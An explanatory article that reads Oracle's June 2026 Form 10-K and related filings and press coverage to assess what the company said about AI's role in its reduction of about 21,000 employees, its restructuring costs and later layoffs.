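# What Oracle's June 2026 annual report says about AI and job cuts

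## What did Oracle file in June 2026, and what is an annual report to the SEC?

On June 22, 2026, Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company, filed its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Oracle reported about 141,000 full-time employees on May 31, 2026, down about 21,000, or 13 percent, from about 162,000 a year earlier (Oracle, 2025). It attributed some workforce reductions to the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in its own operations and warned that more might follow, but did not give a number for them.

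### Oracle's business

Oracle's revenue rose 17 percent to $67.4 billion while its headcount fell in fiscal 2026, which ran from June 1, 2025 to May 31, 2026.

Larry Ellison founded the company in 1977 and is still its executive chair and chief technology officer. Its best-known product is a database, the kind of program in which a bank or an airline keeps its records. It also owns the programming language Java and sells applications for accounting, personnel management and hospital records. Oracle divides all this into three businesses:

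- Cloud and software brought in 87 percent of revenue in fiscal 2026. Customers either buy a license, run the program on their own machines and pay a yearly fee for support, or they subscribe and use programs and computers in Oracle's data centers.
- Hardware, mostly servers and storage, brought in 5 percent.
- Services, largely consultants who help customers install and run Oracle's products, brought in 8 percent.

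Revenue is a poor guide to where the people work. Services employed about 34,000 of the 141,000, nearly a quarter of the workforce.

Oracle's growth came mostly from cloud infrastructure, which is computing power, storage and networking for rent. Infrastructure revenue rose 77 percent in fiscal 2026, to $18.1 billion. Revenue from cloud applications, which are finished programs, grew 11 percent, while sales of traditional software licenses fell 9 percent. Infrastructure now makes up more than half of Oracle's cloud revenue, up from about a third two years earlier.

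AI is the main reason. AI developers need very large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs) to train and run their models, and Oracle rents out these chips. Its recent data-center deals include ones with OpenAI and Meta, as Singh (2026) reported for Reuters in *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption*. The value of contracted work that Oracle has not yet booked as revenue rose from $138 billion to $638 billion in a year. Most of the increase in the last two quarters came from large AI contracts in which the customer paid for the GPUs in advance or supplied them, according to Oracle's (2026) June 10 earnings press release. Oracle has to build data centers to meet the demand, and its capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and their equipment, rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion.

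Oracle therefore both sells AI and uses it. It sells AI as rented computing power and as features in its own products, and it describes one version of its database as "engineered to lower labor costs" for the customer. It is also a large employer that uses AI in its own work, much of which runs on the same applications it sells. Either role can lead to job cuts, and the two are easy to confuse. Oracle's use of AI could eliminate a job by automating the task. Its business of selling AI could also eliminate a job if the company wants the money for data centers, even if no task has been automated.

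### What a Form 10-K is

Oracle's June 22 filing is a Form 10-K, the annual report that most companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must file with the SEC. Foreign companies usually file on other forms. SEC rules fix the topics and their order, so readers can compare reports from different years or companies. After each of the first three quarters of its financial year, a company files a shorter report, the Form 10-Q. Auditors give an opinion on the accounts in a 10-K but not on those in a 10-Q. Oracle's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2025), for the quarter to August 31, 2025, labels its financial statements "Unaudited" on the contents page.

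A company writes its own 10-K and is responsible for the content. The SEC sets the disclosure requirements but "does not vouch for the accuracy" of the report, according to *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the agency's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy. SEC staff also review filings and may send comments where a disclosure seems deficient or unclear. They must look at each company's financial statements at least once every three years. The company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report. Oracle's two chief executives, Clayton Magouyrk and Michael Sicilia, signed on June 22, as did its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, who had joined in April.

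A 10-K is meant for investors, who use it to decide whether to buy, hold or sell. Lenders, stock analysts and journalists read it too. *How to read a 10-K* (2020), a guide for business reporters, recommends the annual form over the quarterly one because it contains much more information. Anyone can download the filings for free from EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Singh's report on Oracle's headcount appeared the day Oracle filed its 10-K.

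### The four parts that matter here

Oracle's report is more than a hundred pages long, not counting exhibits. Most of those pages have nothing to do with jobs, but four parts do. Oracle's management is responsible for the text of all four. The accounting firm Ernst & Young, Oracle's auditor since 2002, gives its opinion only on the last part, the financial statements and their notes.

**The business section** comes first and describes what the company sells, whom it competes with and whom it employs. It gives the figure of 141,000 employees, with one breakdown between the United States and other countries and another by type of work. The figure is a rounded count of full-time employees on a single day, so it leaves out contractors. The fall of 21,000 is the net result of a year of hiring, resignations and layoffs, so the number of people Oracle laid off could well be different. The audit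 opinion does not cover this section, including the headcount.

**The risk factors** follow. These are passages describing what could harm the business or its investors. Oracle's fill nearly twenty pages and range from cyberattacks to exchange rates. Companies use risk factors to describe what might go wrong, mostly with the verbs "may" and "could", and seldom say what they are doing about it. Oracle's statement that AI has reduced its workforce appears here, in a risk factor about the disruption that restructurings cause. The harm it describes is to the company, through lost expertise, lower morale and savings that fail to arrive. It is tenth of the fourteen business and operational risks, well after the risk that Oracle's AI products might disappoint. The auditors give no opinion on risk factors either.

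**Management's discussion**, or MD&A, is where management explains the year's results. The SEC's guide describes it as a place for management "to tell its story in its own words", though the company must cover certain matters, including known trends that could materially affect its results. ("Material" means important enough that a reasonable investor would take it into account.) Here Oracle compares fiscal 2026 with fiscal 2025 line by line and explains the changes, including the jump in spending on job cuts. Many of the figures come from the audited accounts, but the audit opinion does not cover management's explanations.

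**The financial statements and their notes** include the balance sheet, the income statement and the statement of cash flows, along with notes that explain the figures. This is the part that Ernst & Young audited. In its report, dated June 22, the firm concluded that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" Oracle's finances, and it gave a separate favorable opinion on the company's internal financial controls. Its opinion on the statements covers the notes, including Note 7 on restructuring, which also mentions AI.

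Ernst & Young's audit provides only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, based on evidence for a sample of the amounts and disclosures. The firm singled out one item as especially difficult to judge, Oracle's uncertain tax positions. Nothing in the firm's report suggests that it investigated why particular jobs had ended.

### What a restructuring plan is, and how its cost reaches the accounts

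A restructuring plan is a management-approved program for changing how a company is organized, usually by cutting staff, ending contracts or giving up offices. Oracle routinely adopts such plans. One that began in fiscal 2024 was largely complete by May 2025. During fiscal 2026, management approved another, called the 2026 Restructuring Plan, and later enlarged it. Oracle expects this plan to cost up to $2.1 billion, mostly in severance, which is money paid to employees the company lets go.

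Oracle records severance as a restructuring expense. It charges the expected amount against profit in the period when it becomes obligated to pay, even if the employee receives the money months later. Any unpaid amount is a liability on the balance sheet. If the estimate proves too high or too low, Oracle adjusts it.

Oracle's figures for the 2026 plan show each step:

| Step | Amount in fiscal 2026 |
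|---|---|
| Initial estimates charged as expense | $1,640 million |
| Later upward adjustments | $164 million |
| Total expense for the plan | $1,804 million |
| Cash already paid out | $1,236 million |
| Still owed on May 31, 2026 | $567 million |

A currency adjustment and similar items account for the missing $1 million. Oracle had not yet recorded about $300 million of the expected cost.

The income statement has a slightly larger figure, $1,838 million, on a line called "restructuring and other". That line combines the plan's expense with small corrections to older plans and $59 million of unrelated operating costs. Singh reported this figure as $1.84 billion in spending on severance and other exit costs. That is nearly right as a measure of expense, but Oracle paid out less cash during the year, $1,341 million under all its restructuring plans.

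This accounting limits what readers can learn about AI in two ways. First, the expense measures the cost of laying people off. The wage savings appear separately as lower costs in sales, services or research, where they are mixed with the effects of pay rises, new hiring and other payroll changes. Second, the accounts break down severance by business but not by the reason for the job cuts, so severance for a support engineer whose work a chatbot has taken over goes into the same total as severance for a salesperson whose product Oracle has dropped.

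### Press releases, earnings calls and memos

Oracle published its results in an earnings press release on June 10, twelve days before it filed the 10-K. An earnings press release is a company's own announcement of its quarterly or annual figures. Oracle also sent the release to the SEC, but a company decides what to emphasize in such a document, and Oracle emphasized record revenue, earnings per share and contracts. It gave no headcount and did not mention layoffs. The closest it came was a remark that profit had grown because of rising revenue and "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter". Ernst & Young had not yet signed its audit report when the release came out.

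The profit figure attached to that remark was non-GAAP operating income of $8.6 billion for the fourth quarter. GAAP stands for Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the standard US accounting rules. Companies may also publish profit figures that depart from these rules, provided they show the difference. In the tables that Oracle (2026) attached to the release for the SEC, the difference includes $823 million of restructuring and other expenses, which the non-GAAP figure leaves out. So any wages that Oracle saved by employing fewer people raised this measure of profit, but the severance it paid did not lower it. Under the standard rules, operating income for the quarter was $6.1 billion.

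On the afternoon of June 10, Oracle also held an earnings call, a conference call in which executives present the results and take questions, usually from stock analysts. Calls can reveal more than written documents because people outside the company ask the questions. But executives often improvise their answers, and they don't have to cover a fixed list of topics, as a company must in a 10-K.

A memo to staff addresses employees who want to know whether they still have a job. No rules prescribe its content and no auditor checks it, so management can present its reasons as it likes. Outsiders normally see the text only if the company publishes it or somebody leaks it.

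Press reports of thousands of job cuts at Oracle had circulated for months before the 10-K appeared. Oracle did not respond when Reuters asked for comment on June 22, so reporters and investors had to rely on the wording of the filing.

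## What exactly does the filing say about AI and the workforce?

Oracle says in its 10-K that AI has reduced its workforce and may continue to do so. It also names AI in the notes to the accounts as part of its restructuring plan, and warns in a separate risk factor that it may fail to retrain employees for AI tools. But management attributes the jump in restructuring expense mainly to the company's emphasis on cloud products, and does not mention AI in that explanation.

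Nearly everything the filing says about AI and the workforce is in three sentences, two on page 22 and one on page 86. Oracle never connects them, so readers have to do that themselves, and what they conclude depends on small words such as "will", "may" and "including".

### The risk factor on restructurings

The filing's plainest statement about AI and the workforce is in the risk factor about disruption from restructurings. Oracle begins there with its restructuring plan, under which it has made, "and will continue to make, adjustments to our workforce". It attributes these adjustments to changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, acquisitions, and "other internal and external considerations". The list doesn't mention AI, although the last item could include it. Oracle adds that it may start new restructuring plans.

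In a separate sentence, Oracle also cites "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations", which it says "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

Oracle is definite about AI's role in past job reductions, and doesn't soften the claim by saying that AI contributed to them or might have. It says only that AI "may" lead to reductions in the future. Oracle uses "will" for the restructuring plan and its listed reasons, so reporting that it *will* keep cutting jobs because of AI misapplies that wording.

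But the "may" is poor evidence of whether Oracle expects AI-related reductions to stop or expects many more. Oracle could be sure of further cuts under the plan, because management had approved it and part of the expected cost was still to come, while the 10-K describes no separate program for AI-related reductions. "May continue" is also a stock phrase in the filing. Oracle writes that it has faced, "and may continue to face", difficulty in finding power for its data centers, and that it has incurred and "may continue to incur" expenses from cyberattacks, though it can hardly doubt that there will be more attacks.

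The filing does not say that Oracle will need fewer people as it deploys more AI, or that better models will take over more of its employees' work. Either may be true, but the filing's wording would be just as accurate if every further workforce reduction came from tools that Oracle already uses.

"Reductions to our workforce" is also broader than "layoffs", because it can include posts left empty after someone resigns. Oracle mentions hiring freezes in the filing's next paragraph as another source of disruption, without linking them to AI. The sentence about reductions also gives no dates. Oracle first published it in the fiscal 2026 report, but "have resulted" could include reductions from before June 2025.

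### Note 7 in the audited accounts

Oracle describes AI as part of the restructuring plan only in Note 7. There, it presents the 2026 Restructuring Plan as a way to carry out certain strategic measures and make operations more efficient, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions".

The word "including" indicates that AI was one means among several. How many others Oracle had in mind depends on how one reads the closing phrase, "and other operational activities". Oracle may mean that it adopted AI across certain functions and other activities, or that it sought efficiency through AI and through other activities. The second reading seems likelier because Oracle has long ended its descriptions of restructuring plans with a similar phrase. On either reading, Oracle gives AI no particular weight in the note.

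It is reasonable to conclude that Oracle let some people go because of AI if some of the plan's efficiencies come through AI, since most of its costs are severance. Oracle doesn't write in Note 7 that AI did anyone's job, and software can make a company more efficient without dismissals, for instance by speeding up work that the same people keep doing. Still, together with the direct statement in the risk factor, the plan's heavy spending on severance makes the conclusion fairly safe.

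The same note covers the 2024 Restructuring Plan in an adjacent paragraph. Oracle attributes that plan to "our acquisitions and certain other operational activities" and does not mention AI, so it cites AI for the newer plan but not for every restructuring.

The two passages also differ in scope. Oracle refers to AI "across our operations" in the risk factor and to AI in "certain functions", which it does not name, in Note 7. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can use AI nearly everywhere but reorganize only some departments around it.

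### Management's explanation of the plan

Management's discussion gives the fullest account of the plan's purpose, and that account does not mention AI. Oracle writes that most of the plan's initiatives served its "continued emphasis" on developing, selling and delivering cloud products. It adds that some of the savings were offset by investments in "resources and geographies" that it believes suit the cloud business better, including the development of its newer cloud infrastructure.

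That describes a company moving resources around. Some employees leave, and Oracle spends part of what it saves on other staff, places or equipment in order to sell more cloud services. One would expect that broad purpose from the growth figures, and it would make sense even if Oracle used no AI internally.

"The majority" refers to initiatives, and Oracle does not say how large each initiative was. The sentence would be true even if Oracle had carried out ten small reorganizations in the cloud business and one very large one in customer support. It therefore does not show what share of the departing employees worked in each area.

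Management also doesn't mention AI when it discusses changes in staff costs line by line. Oracle attributes a fall in sales and marketing expenses mainly to lower employee-related expenses, and it reports that these expenses fell by $54 million in the services business. Employee-related expenses in research and development, including stock awards, rose by $234 million. Oracle doesn't give a reason for any of these changes, so the omission of AI here is not very informative.

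### AI as a reason to hire and retrain

Oracle also describes AI as requiring people. In the risk factor on key employees, directly after the one on restructurings, it warns that AI tools may call for new skills and that it "may not be successful in reskilling current employees". The warning concerns employees who stay, and it implies that Oracle is giving them AI tools and expects their jobs to change. Oracle doesn't say what happens to employees it cannot retrain.

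In the same risk factor, Oracle writes that finding and keeping people with expertise in AI computing has become "increasingly difficult" as demand for AI infrastructure has grown. In the risk factor on its AI products, it counts "infrastructure and headcount" among its investments in AI. Oracle therefore hired or assigned people to AI work while AI was reducing its workforce elsewhere. The fall of about 21,000 employees is a net figure that reflects any hiring for AI as well as the reductions.

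The business section now lists AI first among the subjects in which employees can take training. Employees received more than 4.2 million hours of training in fiscal 2026, down from more than 4.7 million the year before, roughly in line with the decline in the workforce. Oracle filled only 20 percent of its open positions above entry level from inside the company, compared with 29 percent in fiscal 2025. That share would probably have risen if Oracle had been moving many people out of shrinking jobs and into growing ones. But the figure covers all such openings and Oracle doesn't explain the fall, so it is at most weak evidence that redeployment was limited.

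### Do these accounts conflict?

The risk factor and Note 7 are mostly consistent, but they differ on whether AI-related reductions belong to the restructuring plan. The risk factor's "in addition" suggests that these reductions come on top of the plan, while Note 7 includes AI in it. The simplest reading is that "in addition" introduces another point, not another group of employees. On that reading, some AI-related reductions took place under the plan, and others may have happened outside it, for example through vacancies that Oracle chose not to fill. Oracle does not say how many fall into each group.

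If AI is part of the plan, and Oracle will continue to make adjustments under the plan, then some of those adjustments could well involve AI. This is an inference from two passages more than sixty pages apart. It does not justify reading the filing's "may" as "will", because the remaining cuts might all be in parts of the plan unrelated to AI.

A second apparent conflict is over whether AI or the cloud was the reason for the cuts. Both could be, because selling more cloud services is an aim, and using AI to do the same work with fewer people is one way to pursue it. Suppose Oracle gives a team of programmers a code generator, finds that six people can now write the cloud application that ten used to write, and lays off the other four. Management could truthfully describe this either as an initiative to develop cloud products or as a reduction that resulted from AI.

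Nobody can work out AI's share of the cuts by subtracting the cloud business's share, because the two categories overlap, and the overlap might be small or very large. Even if most initiatives served the cloud business, AI could still account for most of the cuts.

It is harder to interpret why management doesn't mention AI when explaining the restructuring expense. Oracle may have reused old text. It gives the purpose of the 2024 and 2026 plans in a single sentence, as if they were the same, and refers readers to Note 7 for more. That looks like a standard paragraph with the new plan's name added, in which case nobody decided to leave AI out. But the expense had risen nearly sixfold, and if AI had been the main cause, this was an obvious place to mention it. The omission is some evidence that AI wasn't the dominant reason, but hardly any evidence that it wasn't one of the reasons.

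### What changed from the previous year's report

Oracle's fiscal 2025 report included a risk factor on restructurings with the same heading and list of reasons, from management changes to acquisitions, but it had no sentence on AI and job reductions. Several of the other, smaller differences between the two reports also concern AI.

| Subject | Fiscal 2025 report | Fiscal 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
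| Restructuring | Oracle "periodically" restructures | Oracle has a plan and "will continue" to adjust its workforce under it; it may start others |
| AI and job reductions | No mention | AI has reduced the workforce and may continue to |
| Productivity after a restructuring | "Temporarily reduced" while employees adjust | "Reduced" |
| Skills for AI tools | No mention | Oracle may fail to retrain employees |
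| Hiring for AI | Intense competition for skilled staff, "especially in the AI field" | The same, and growing difficulty in finding people with AI computing expertise |
| Investment in AI | "Significant resources" | Investments "in infrastructure and headcount" |
| Training subjects | AI not listed | AI listed first |

In 2025 Oracle told investors that restructurings had led to "temporarily reduced productivity while employees adjust to the restructuring". In 2026 it dropped "temporarily" and the clause about employees adjusting. This could be read as an admission that the productivity loss now lasts longer, perhaps because so many experienced people left in a single year.

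That reading is possible but not well supported. Oracle applies the warning to restructurings in general and does not tie it to AI. It also trimmed reassuring language elsewhere in the same risk factors, so this change seems to be part of a broader edit. For example, Oracle said in 2025 that it accepted worse terms from suppliers to "avoid" shortages, but in 2026 it said only that it did so to "minimize" them. We can say with confidence only that Oracle no longer tells investors that the lost productivity will come back.

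The new AI sentence is a different sort of change because it adds a subject, AI's possible effect on Oracle's own staff, rather than softening or strengthening earlier wording. Oracle discussed AI at length in its 2025 risk factors, but mainly as a product that might disappoint customers or break the law.

### When the AI wording first appeared

Oracle did not mention AI when it first described the 2026 Restructuring Plan. In its *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to August 31, Oracle (2025) attributed the plan to "our acquisitions and certain other operational activities". For risk factors, it referred readers to the fiscal 2025 report, which had no sentence about AI and jobs, and it did not add one. In its 10-Q for the quarter to November 30, Oracle (2025) repeated the description of the plan, changing only the period in which management had acted, from the "first quarter" of the year to the "first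 half".

Oracle first explicitly linked AI to its workforce in a March 10 press release on its results for the quarter to February 28 (Oracle, 2026). It said AI models for generating computer code had become so efficient that it was reorganizing its product development teams into "smaller, more agile and productive groups". It said the technology was allowing it to "build more software in less time with fewer people", and that it was building more applications for more industries at a lower cost.

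Oracle's March statement is more specific than anything about AI and staffing in the June 10-K. It identifies a kind of tool, a group of employees and how one affects the other. But it gives no count, and "fewer people" may mean fewer for each product instead of fewer in total, since a company can divide the same number of programmers into more, smaller teams. The two documents also differ in tone, though both accounts can be true given the documents' different purposes. In March Oracle presented smaller teams as a benefit that led to more competitive and more profitable products, while in June it listed workforce reductions in a passage about lost knowledge and damaged morale.

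By June 22, Oracle had rewritten the description of the plan in its accounts, removing the mention of acquisitions and adding AI. Management had also "further supplemented" the plan, whose expected cost had grown from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion since the November report. Oracle added the AI wording after that report, possibly as early as March, in the 10-Q for the quarter to February 28, or as late as June.

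AI may have been the reason for the additional cuts, or it may have played a part from the beginning and Oracle only later thought it worth stating. Oracle's sentence covers the original plan and the supplement together, so it does not show which explanation is right. Oracle's first description of the plan used the same stock wording as for the 2024 plan, so it is little evidence of what management was thinking in the summer of 2025.

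By the end of November, Oracle had recorded nearly half of the plan's fiscal 2026 expense under a description that did not mention AI, so it did not announce from the start that it was replacing employees with AI.

### What Oracle left out

Oracle does not say how many jobs AI eliminated or what share of the reduction it accounts for. The plural "reductions" implies more than one occasion, but the sentence would be accurate whether AI had ended a few hundred jobs or fifteen thousand.

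Oracle breaks down its headcount and severance and reports about 2.6 million monthly views of its online training material, but it gives no separate figure for AI in any of these categories. This doesn't show that Oracle is withholding a count of jobs lost to AI. To produce one, a company would first have to decide what counts as such a job, and the 10-K contains no definition.

Several other things are missing:

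- The functions. Oracle refers to "certain functions" and names none. Readers who know the March press release can add product development, but they cannot tell whether Oracle also had support, sales or finance in mind.
- The tools. Oracle writes of "AI technologies" and "AI tools", with no indication of whether these are its own products or another company's, or what they do.
- The form of the reductions. They could be layoffs, unfilled vacancies or a mixture.
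- The savings. Oracle estimates the total cost of its restructuring plan, but gives no figure for what it saves by using AI in place of employees.
- A forecast. "May continue" has no amount and no period attached to it.

Oracle also never directly discusses or explains its reduction of 21,000 employees, and the passages about AI do not address why it happened. The workforce passage on page 10 gives the headcount at the end of May 2026 without comparing it with the year before. Readers get the reduction by subtracting that headcount from the one in the previous year's report.

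### How the press reported the wording

Some outlets kept close to the filing's text. In Singh's headline for Reuters, the workforce shrank "amid AI adoption", which means only that the two happened together. GDN Online (2026) reported that Oracle's restructuring was "partly driven by the adoption of AI across its operations", and gave the plan's other reasons in a separate paragraph. "Partly" is the outlet's word, but it fairly summarizes a note in which AI is one of several means.

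Verdict's *Oracle slashes 21000 jobs* (2026) was less exact. It reported that Oracle attributed "these job reductions" to several factors, from management changes to acquisitions, and ended the list with the expanded use of AI. Oracle's own list doesn't include AI, which the filing mentions two sentences later in a separate statement. The error is mild, because Oracle does make AI part of the plan in Note 7. But the merged list presents AI as another reason for a particular set of cuts, and it suggests that Oracle had explained the whole fall in headcount. The headline also treats 21,000 as the number of jobs Oracle cut, when it is the net reduction in headcount.

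Oracle does not attribute 21,000 job cuts to AI in the filing. A headline saying it did would combine a number drawn from one part of this 10-K and from the previous year's with a cause given in another part. It would also leave out Oracle's other reasons, including the emphasis on cloud products behind most of the plan's initiatives.

In half of the sentence, Oracle says that AI has already reduced its workforce, and a headline can accurately say so. The other half is a warning, and a reader in a hurry could easily mistake the whole sentence for another hypothetical risk and report only that Oracle warned AI *could* cost jobs.

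## Which jobs went, what did the cuts cost, and have they continued?

Oracle ended fiscal 2026 with fewer people in every part of the company, and the largest declines were in research and development and in sales and marketing. It recorded $1.8 billion in charges that year for the 2026 Restructuring Plan. In September 2026 Oracle raised the plan's expected cost to about $2.8 billion and, three days later, began another round of layoffs. It did not disclose the number of layoffs in either the 10-K or its September results.

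### Headcount by type of work and by region

The table compares the workforce figures in Oracle's last two annual reports.

| | May 31, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
| Cloud and software | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
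| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |
| **All employees** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **−21,000** | **−13%** |
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |

Research and sales had half of Oracle's employees in May 2025 but account for 13,000, or 62 percent, of the 21,000 jobs lost. Research includes the product developers, and Oracle said in March that it was reorganizing them into smaller teams because of AI code generators. But sales and marketing shrank faster than research, and Oracle did not mention sales staff in that statement or in the AI passages of the 10-K.

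The United States had 36 percent of the workforce and 43 percent of the reduction. Oracle therefore cut jobs at a higher rate in the United States than abroad, although most of the jobs it cut were abroad.

The percentages are approximate because Oracle rounds its headcounts, apparently to the nearest thousand. The hardware figure is nearly useless, since the true fall could be anything from a handful of people to more than half the staff. Rounding matters less for the large groups. Sales and marketing fell by 16 to 22 percent and research by 12 to 16 percent, so sales shrank proportionally more even allowing for rounding. Headcount also fell proportionally more in the United States (14 to 17 percent) than in other countries (11 to 12 percent). The figures are too imprecise to rank the cuts in services, cloud and administration.

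The cloud row may also not be comparable between the two years. Oracle called this category "Cloud services and license support operations" in its 2025 report and "Cloud and software" a year later. It may have changed only the name, since it renamed the whole business in much the same way. But Oracle also reclassified some of the previous year's amounts in its accounts to fit the new presentation, and it did not publish a revised headcount for 2025. If it also moved staff between categories, part of the change in the cloud row and in at least one other row is due to bookkeeping.

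Long-serving staff do not seem to have fared much worse than newcomers. Average tenure stayed at about eight years, and the share of employees with ten years or more at Oracle rose from 30 to 31 percent. However, these figures only compare the workforce on two dates, and a sharp drop in hiring would raise both even if Oracle had laid off many long-serving employees.

### Why 21,000 is not the number of layoffs

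The 21,000 is a net reduction, so the 10-K is compatible with very different numbers of layoffs. For example, if 8,000 people, about 5 percent of the workforce, chose to leave during the year and Oracle hired 10,000 others, it must have laid off 23,000. With the same departures but only 3,000 hires, it must have laid off 16,000.

The filing does not support the headline of Moon (2026), *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*, although the figure may turn out to be close.

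The notes on stock awards suggest that departures did rise. Oracle pays many employees partly in restricted stock, which they generally receive over four years and only if they stay. In fiscal 2025 Oracle canceled awards covering 7 million shares, about 5 percent of those outstanding at the start of the year. In fiscal 2026 it canceled 12 million, about 10 percent. The doubled rate is consistent with large layoffs, but it doesn't show how many people were laid off, because employees who resign also forfeit stock and a few senior people can hold as much as hundreds of junior ones.

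### When the cuts came

Oracle made cuts in at least two large rounds during fiscal 2026. *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) dates them to the summer of 2025 and March 2026. The second round began on March 31 and affected employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay, according to *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026) in the Russian trade publication Открытые системы. Oracle told those employees, much as it told others in September, that it was eliminating their positions after a review of its business needs, as part of a broader organizational change.

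The accounts fit these dates well. Oracle had charged $982 million to the plan by February 28, including $156 million in the quarter that ended that day, as reported in CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*. Subtraction gives the rest:

| Part of fiscal 2026 | Charged to the plan | Share of the year's charge |
|---|---|---|
| June to November 2025 | $826 million | 46% |
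| December 2025 to February 2026 | $156 million | 9% |
| March to May 2026 | $822 million | 46% |

(The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) Oracle recorded nearly half of the year's charge in the final quarter, which included the March 31 round of job cuts, and little of it in the winter quarter.

Oracle indirectly gave investors notice of the spring cuts in its 10-Q of March 11, nearly three weeks before the round began. The filing raised the plan's expected cost from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion. Oracle had used less than two-thirds of the old budget by then, so the $500 million increase made sense only if management expected much more severance than it had planned for.

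The dates, charges and annual headcounts are well established, but the circulating figures for how many people lost their jobs in each round are outsiders' estimates. Two of these estimates call for some caution.

The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that Oracle might cut as many as 30,000 jobs. News outlets repeated this figure in March, before the second round of cuts, so it was a forecast. It could still be right. If 8,000 people also quit, Oracle would have had to hire about 17,000 to end the year with only 21,000 fewer employees. That is a lot of hiring during a restructuring, but possible for a company that was building data centers as fast as it could.

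Kanchwala's *Oracle Has Begun Another Round Of Layoffs* repeats the other figure, about 12,000 earlier cuts in India, without confirmation from Oracle. Oracle's total headcount outside the United States fell by about 12,000. The Indian figure can be correct only if India accounts for that entire net reduction, or if Oracle offset cuts in India or other countries abroad by hiring. The estimate looks high because the March round also reached Canada, Mexico and Uruguay, but Oracle publishes no headcount for India to check it against.

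### What the plan cost

In Note 7 Oracle divides the cost of the 2026 plan among its three businesses and a fourth category, "Other".

| | Charged in fiscal 2026 | Expected in all | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | $659 million | $786 million | $127 million |
| Hardware | $78 million | $83 million | $5 million |
| Services | $307 million | $399 million | $92 million |
| Other | $760 million | $835 million | $75 million |
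| **Total** | **$1,804 million** | **$2,103 million** | **$299 million** |

The 2024 Restructuring Plan cost $746 million over two years. Oracle recorded well over twice that in charges for the new plan in a single year.

These rows do not correspond to those in the headcount table, because Oracle sorts employees by the work they do and severance by the business that bears the cost. "Other" is the largest category, at 42 percent of the charge, and Oracle describes it only as severance "not related to our operating segments" along with certain other plan costs. Much of it is probably for researchers and administrative staff, who work for all three businesses. That would fit the loss of 7,000 research jobs, but Oracle does not confirm who received the severance.

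The spring cuts evidently reached further into consulting than the earlier ones had. The services business, which is mostly consultants, made up about 13 percent of the cost in the first nine months, according to CRN's report on the March 10-Q. For the whole year its share was 17 percent, so its share in the last quarter must have been about 22 percent. The share of "Other" fell from nearly half to a little over a third.

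### Why $86,000 a person misleads

The $1,804 million expense and the net reduction of 21,000 people do not cover the same people, so dividing one by the other, which gives about $86,000 each, does not show the cost per job cut. Some coverage links the two figures, such as TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce*, which presents the $1.8 billion as a cost of the 21,000 "eliminations".

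The average could be too low. People who resign usually get no severance, but they still lower the headcount if Oracle doesn't replace them. If only 15,000 of the people who left had been laid off, the average cost would be about $120,000.

The average could also be too high. If Oracle laid off 30,000 people and hired many others, the average would be about $60,000. The plan also covers the cost of ending contracts and other exits, so some of the money did not go to employees. The total can include costs for people Oracle had given notice to but who were still on the payroll on May 31, and so counted among the 141,000.

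Even a correct average would be close to the actual severance of few employees, because severance depends on pay, length of service and local law, which differ widely across the countries the plan covered. The $86,000 is safest as a rough check that the total cost is plausible for the number of jobs cut, which it is.

### What happened after the filing

Oracle wrote in June that it "will continue" to adjust its workforce under the plan. Within three months, it had made larger adjustments than the $299 million left in the budget would have covered.

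The first sign of further cuts was an August press report, described in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs*, that Oracle was preparing to cut a double-digit percentage of staff on some teams. Oracle's results for the quarter to August 31 showed little sign of this. In its September 10 press release, Oracle (2026) reported restructuring and other expenses of only $94 million, down from $415 million a year earlier, and mentioned workforce restructurings only in its standard list of risks.

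The next day Oracle filed its 10-Q. After August 31, management had added measures worth about $700 million to the plan, raising its maximum expected cost to about $2.8 billion, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *甲骨文重组计划成本上限增至28亿美元，将进一步推进AI应用* (2026). Oracle enlarged the plan named after fiscal 2026 for use in fiscal 2027 instead of starting a new one, and still described the plan's purpose as including the adoption of AI in certain functions.

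Oracle wrote that the increase covered "additional actions that we expect to take" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*). The $700 million is better understood as a raised estimate of expenses still to come, though Stanciuc describes it as money set aside in a reserve.

The layoffs began on Monday, September 14. Stanciuc, citing Business Insider, writes that Oracle told employees by email that it had eliminated their roles and that this was their last day. Kanchwala writes that the emails arrived at 6 a.m. The passages quoted from the emails give "a broader organizational change" as the reason and do not mention AI, so they cannot show whether AI was behind any of these cuts. Oracle had made no public statement about this round of layoffs by late September, according to Открытые системы.

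To get an idea of which jobs went, Millward looked through dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said Oracle had just laid them off. They had worked in engineering, customer success (staff who help customers get more use out of a product) and other business functions. Their divisions included NetSuite, which makes business software for smaller companies; Cerner, the health-records company Oracle acquired; and cloud infrastructure, the fastest-growing part of Oracle. Such posts are good evidence that the cuts reached a division, but not of how large the cuts were, because some employees are much more likely to post than others.

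A lost job does not always mean that the work has disappeared. Rhos Dyke, who runs a consultancy that installs Oracle's products, told Millward that the layoffs could send more business to firms like Dyke's. Hale (2026) reported in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* that Oracle also kept hiring for AI and data center jobs during the round of layoffs.

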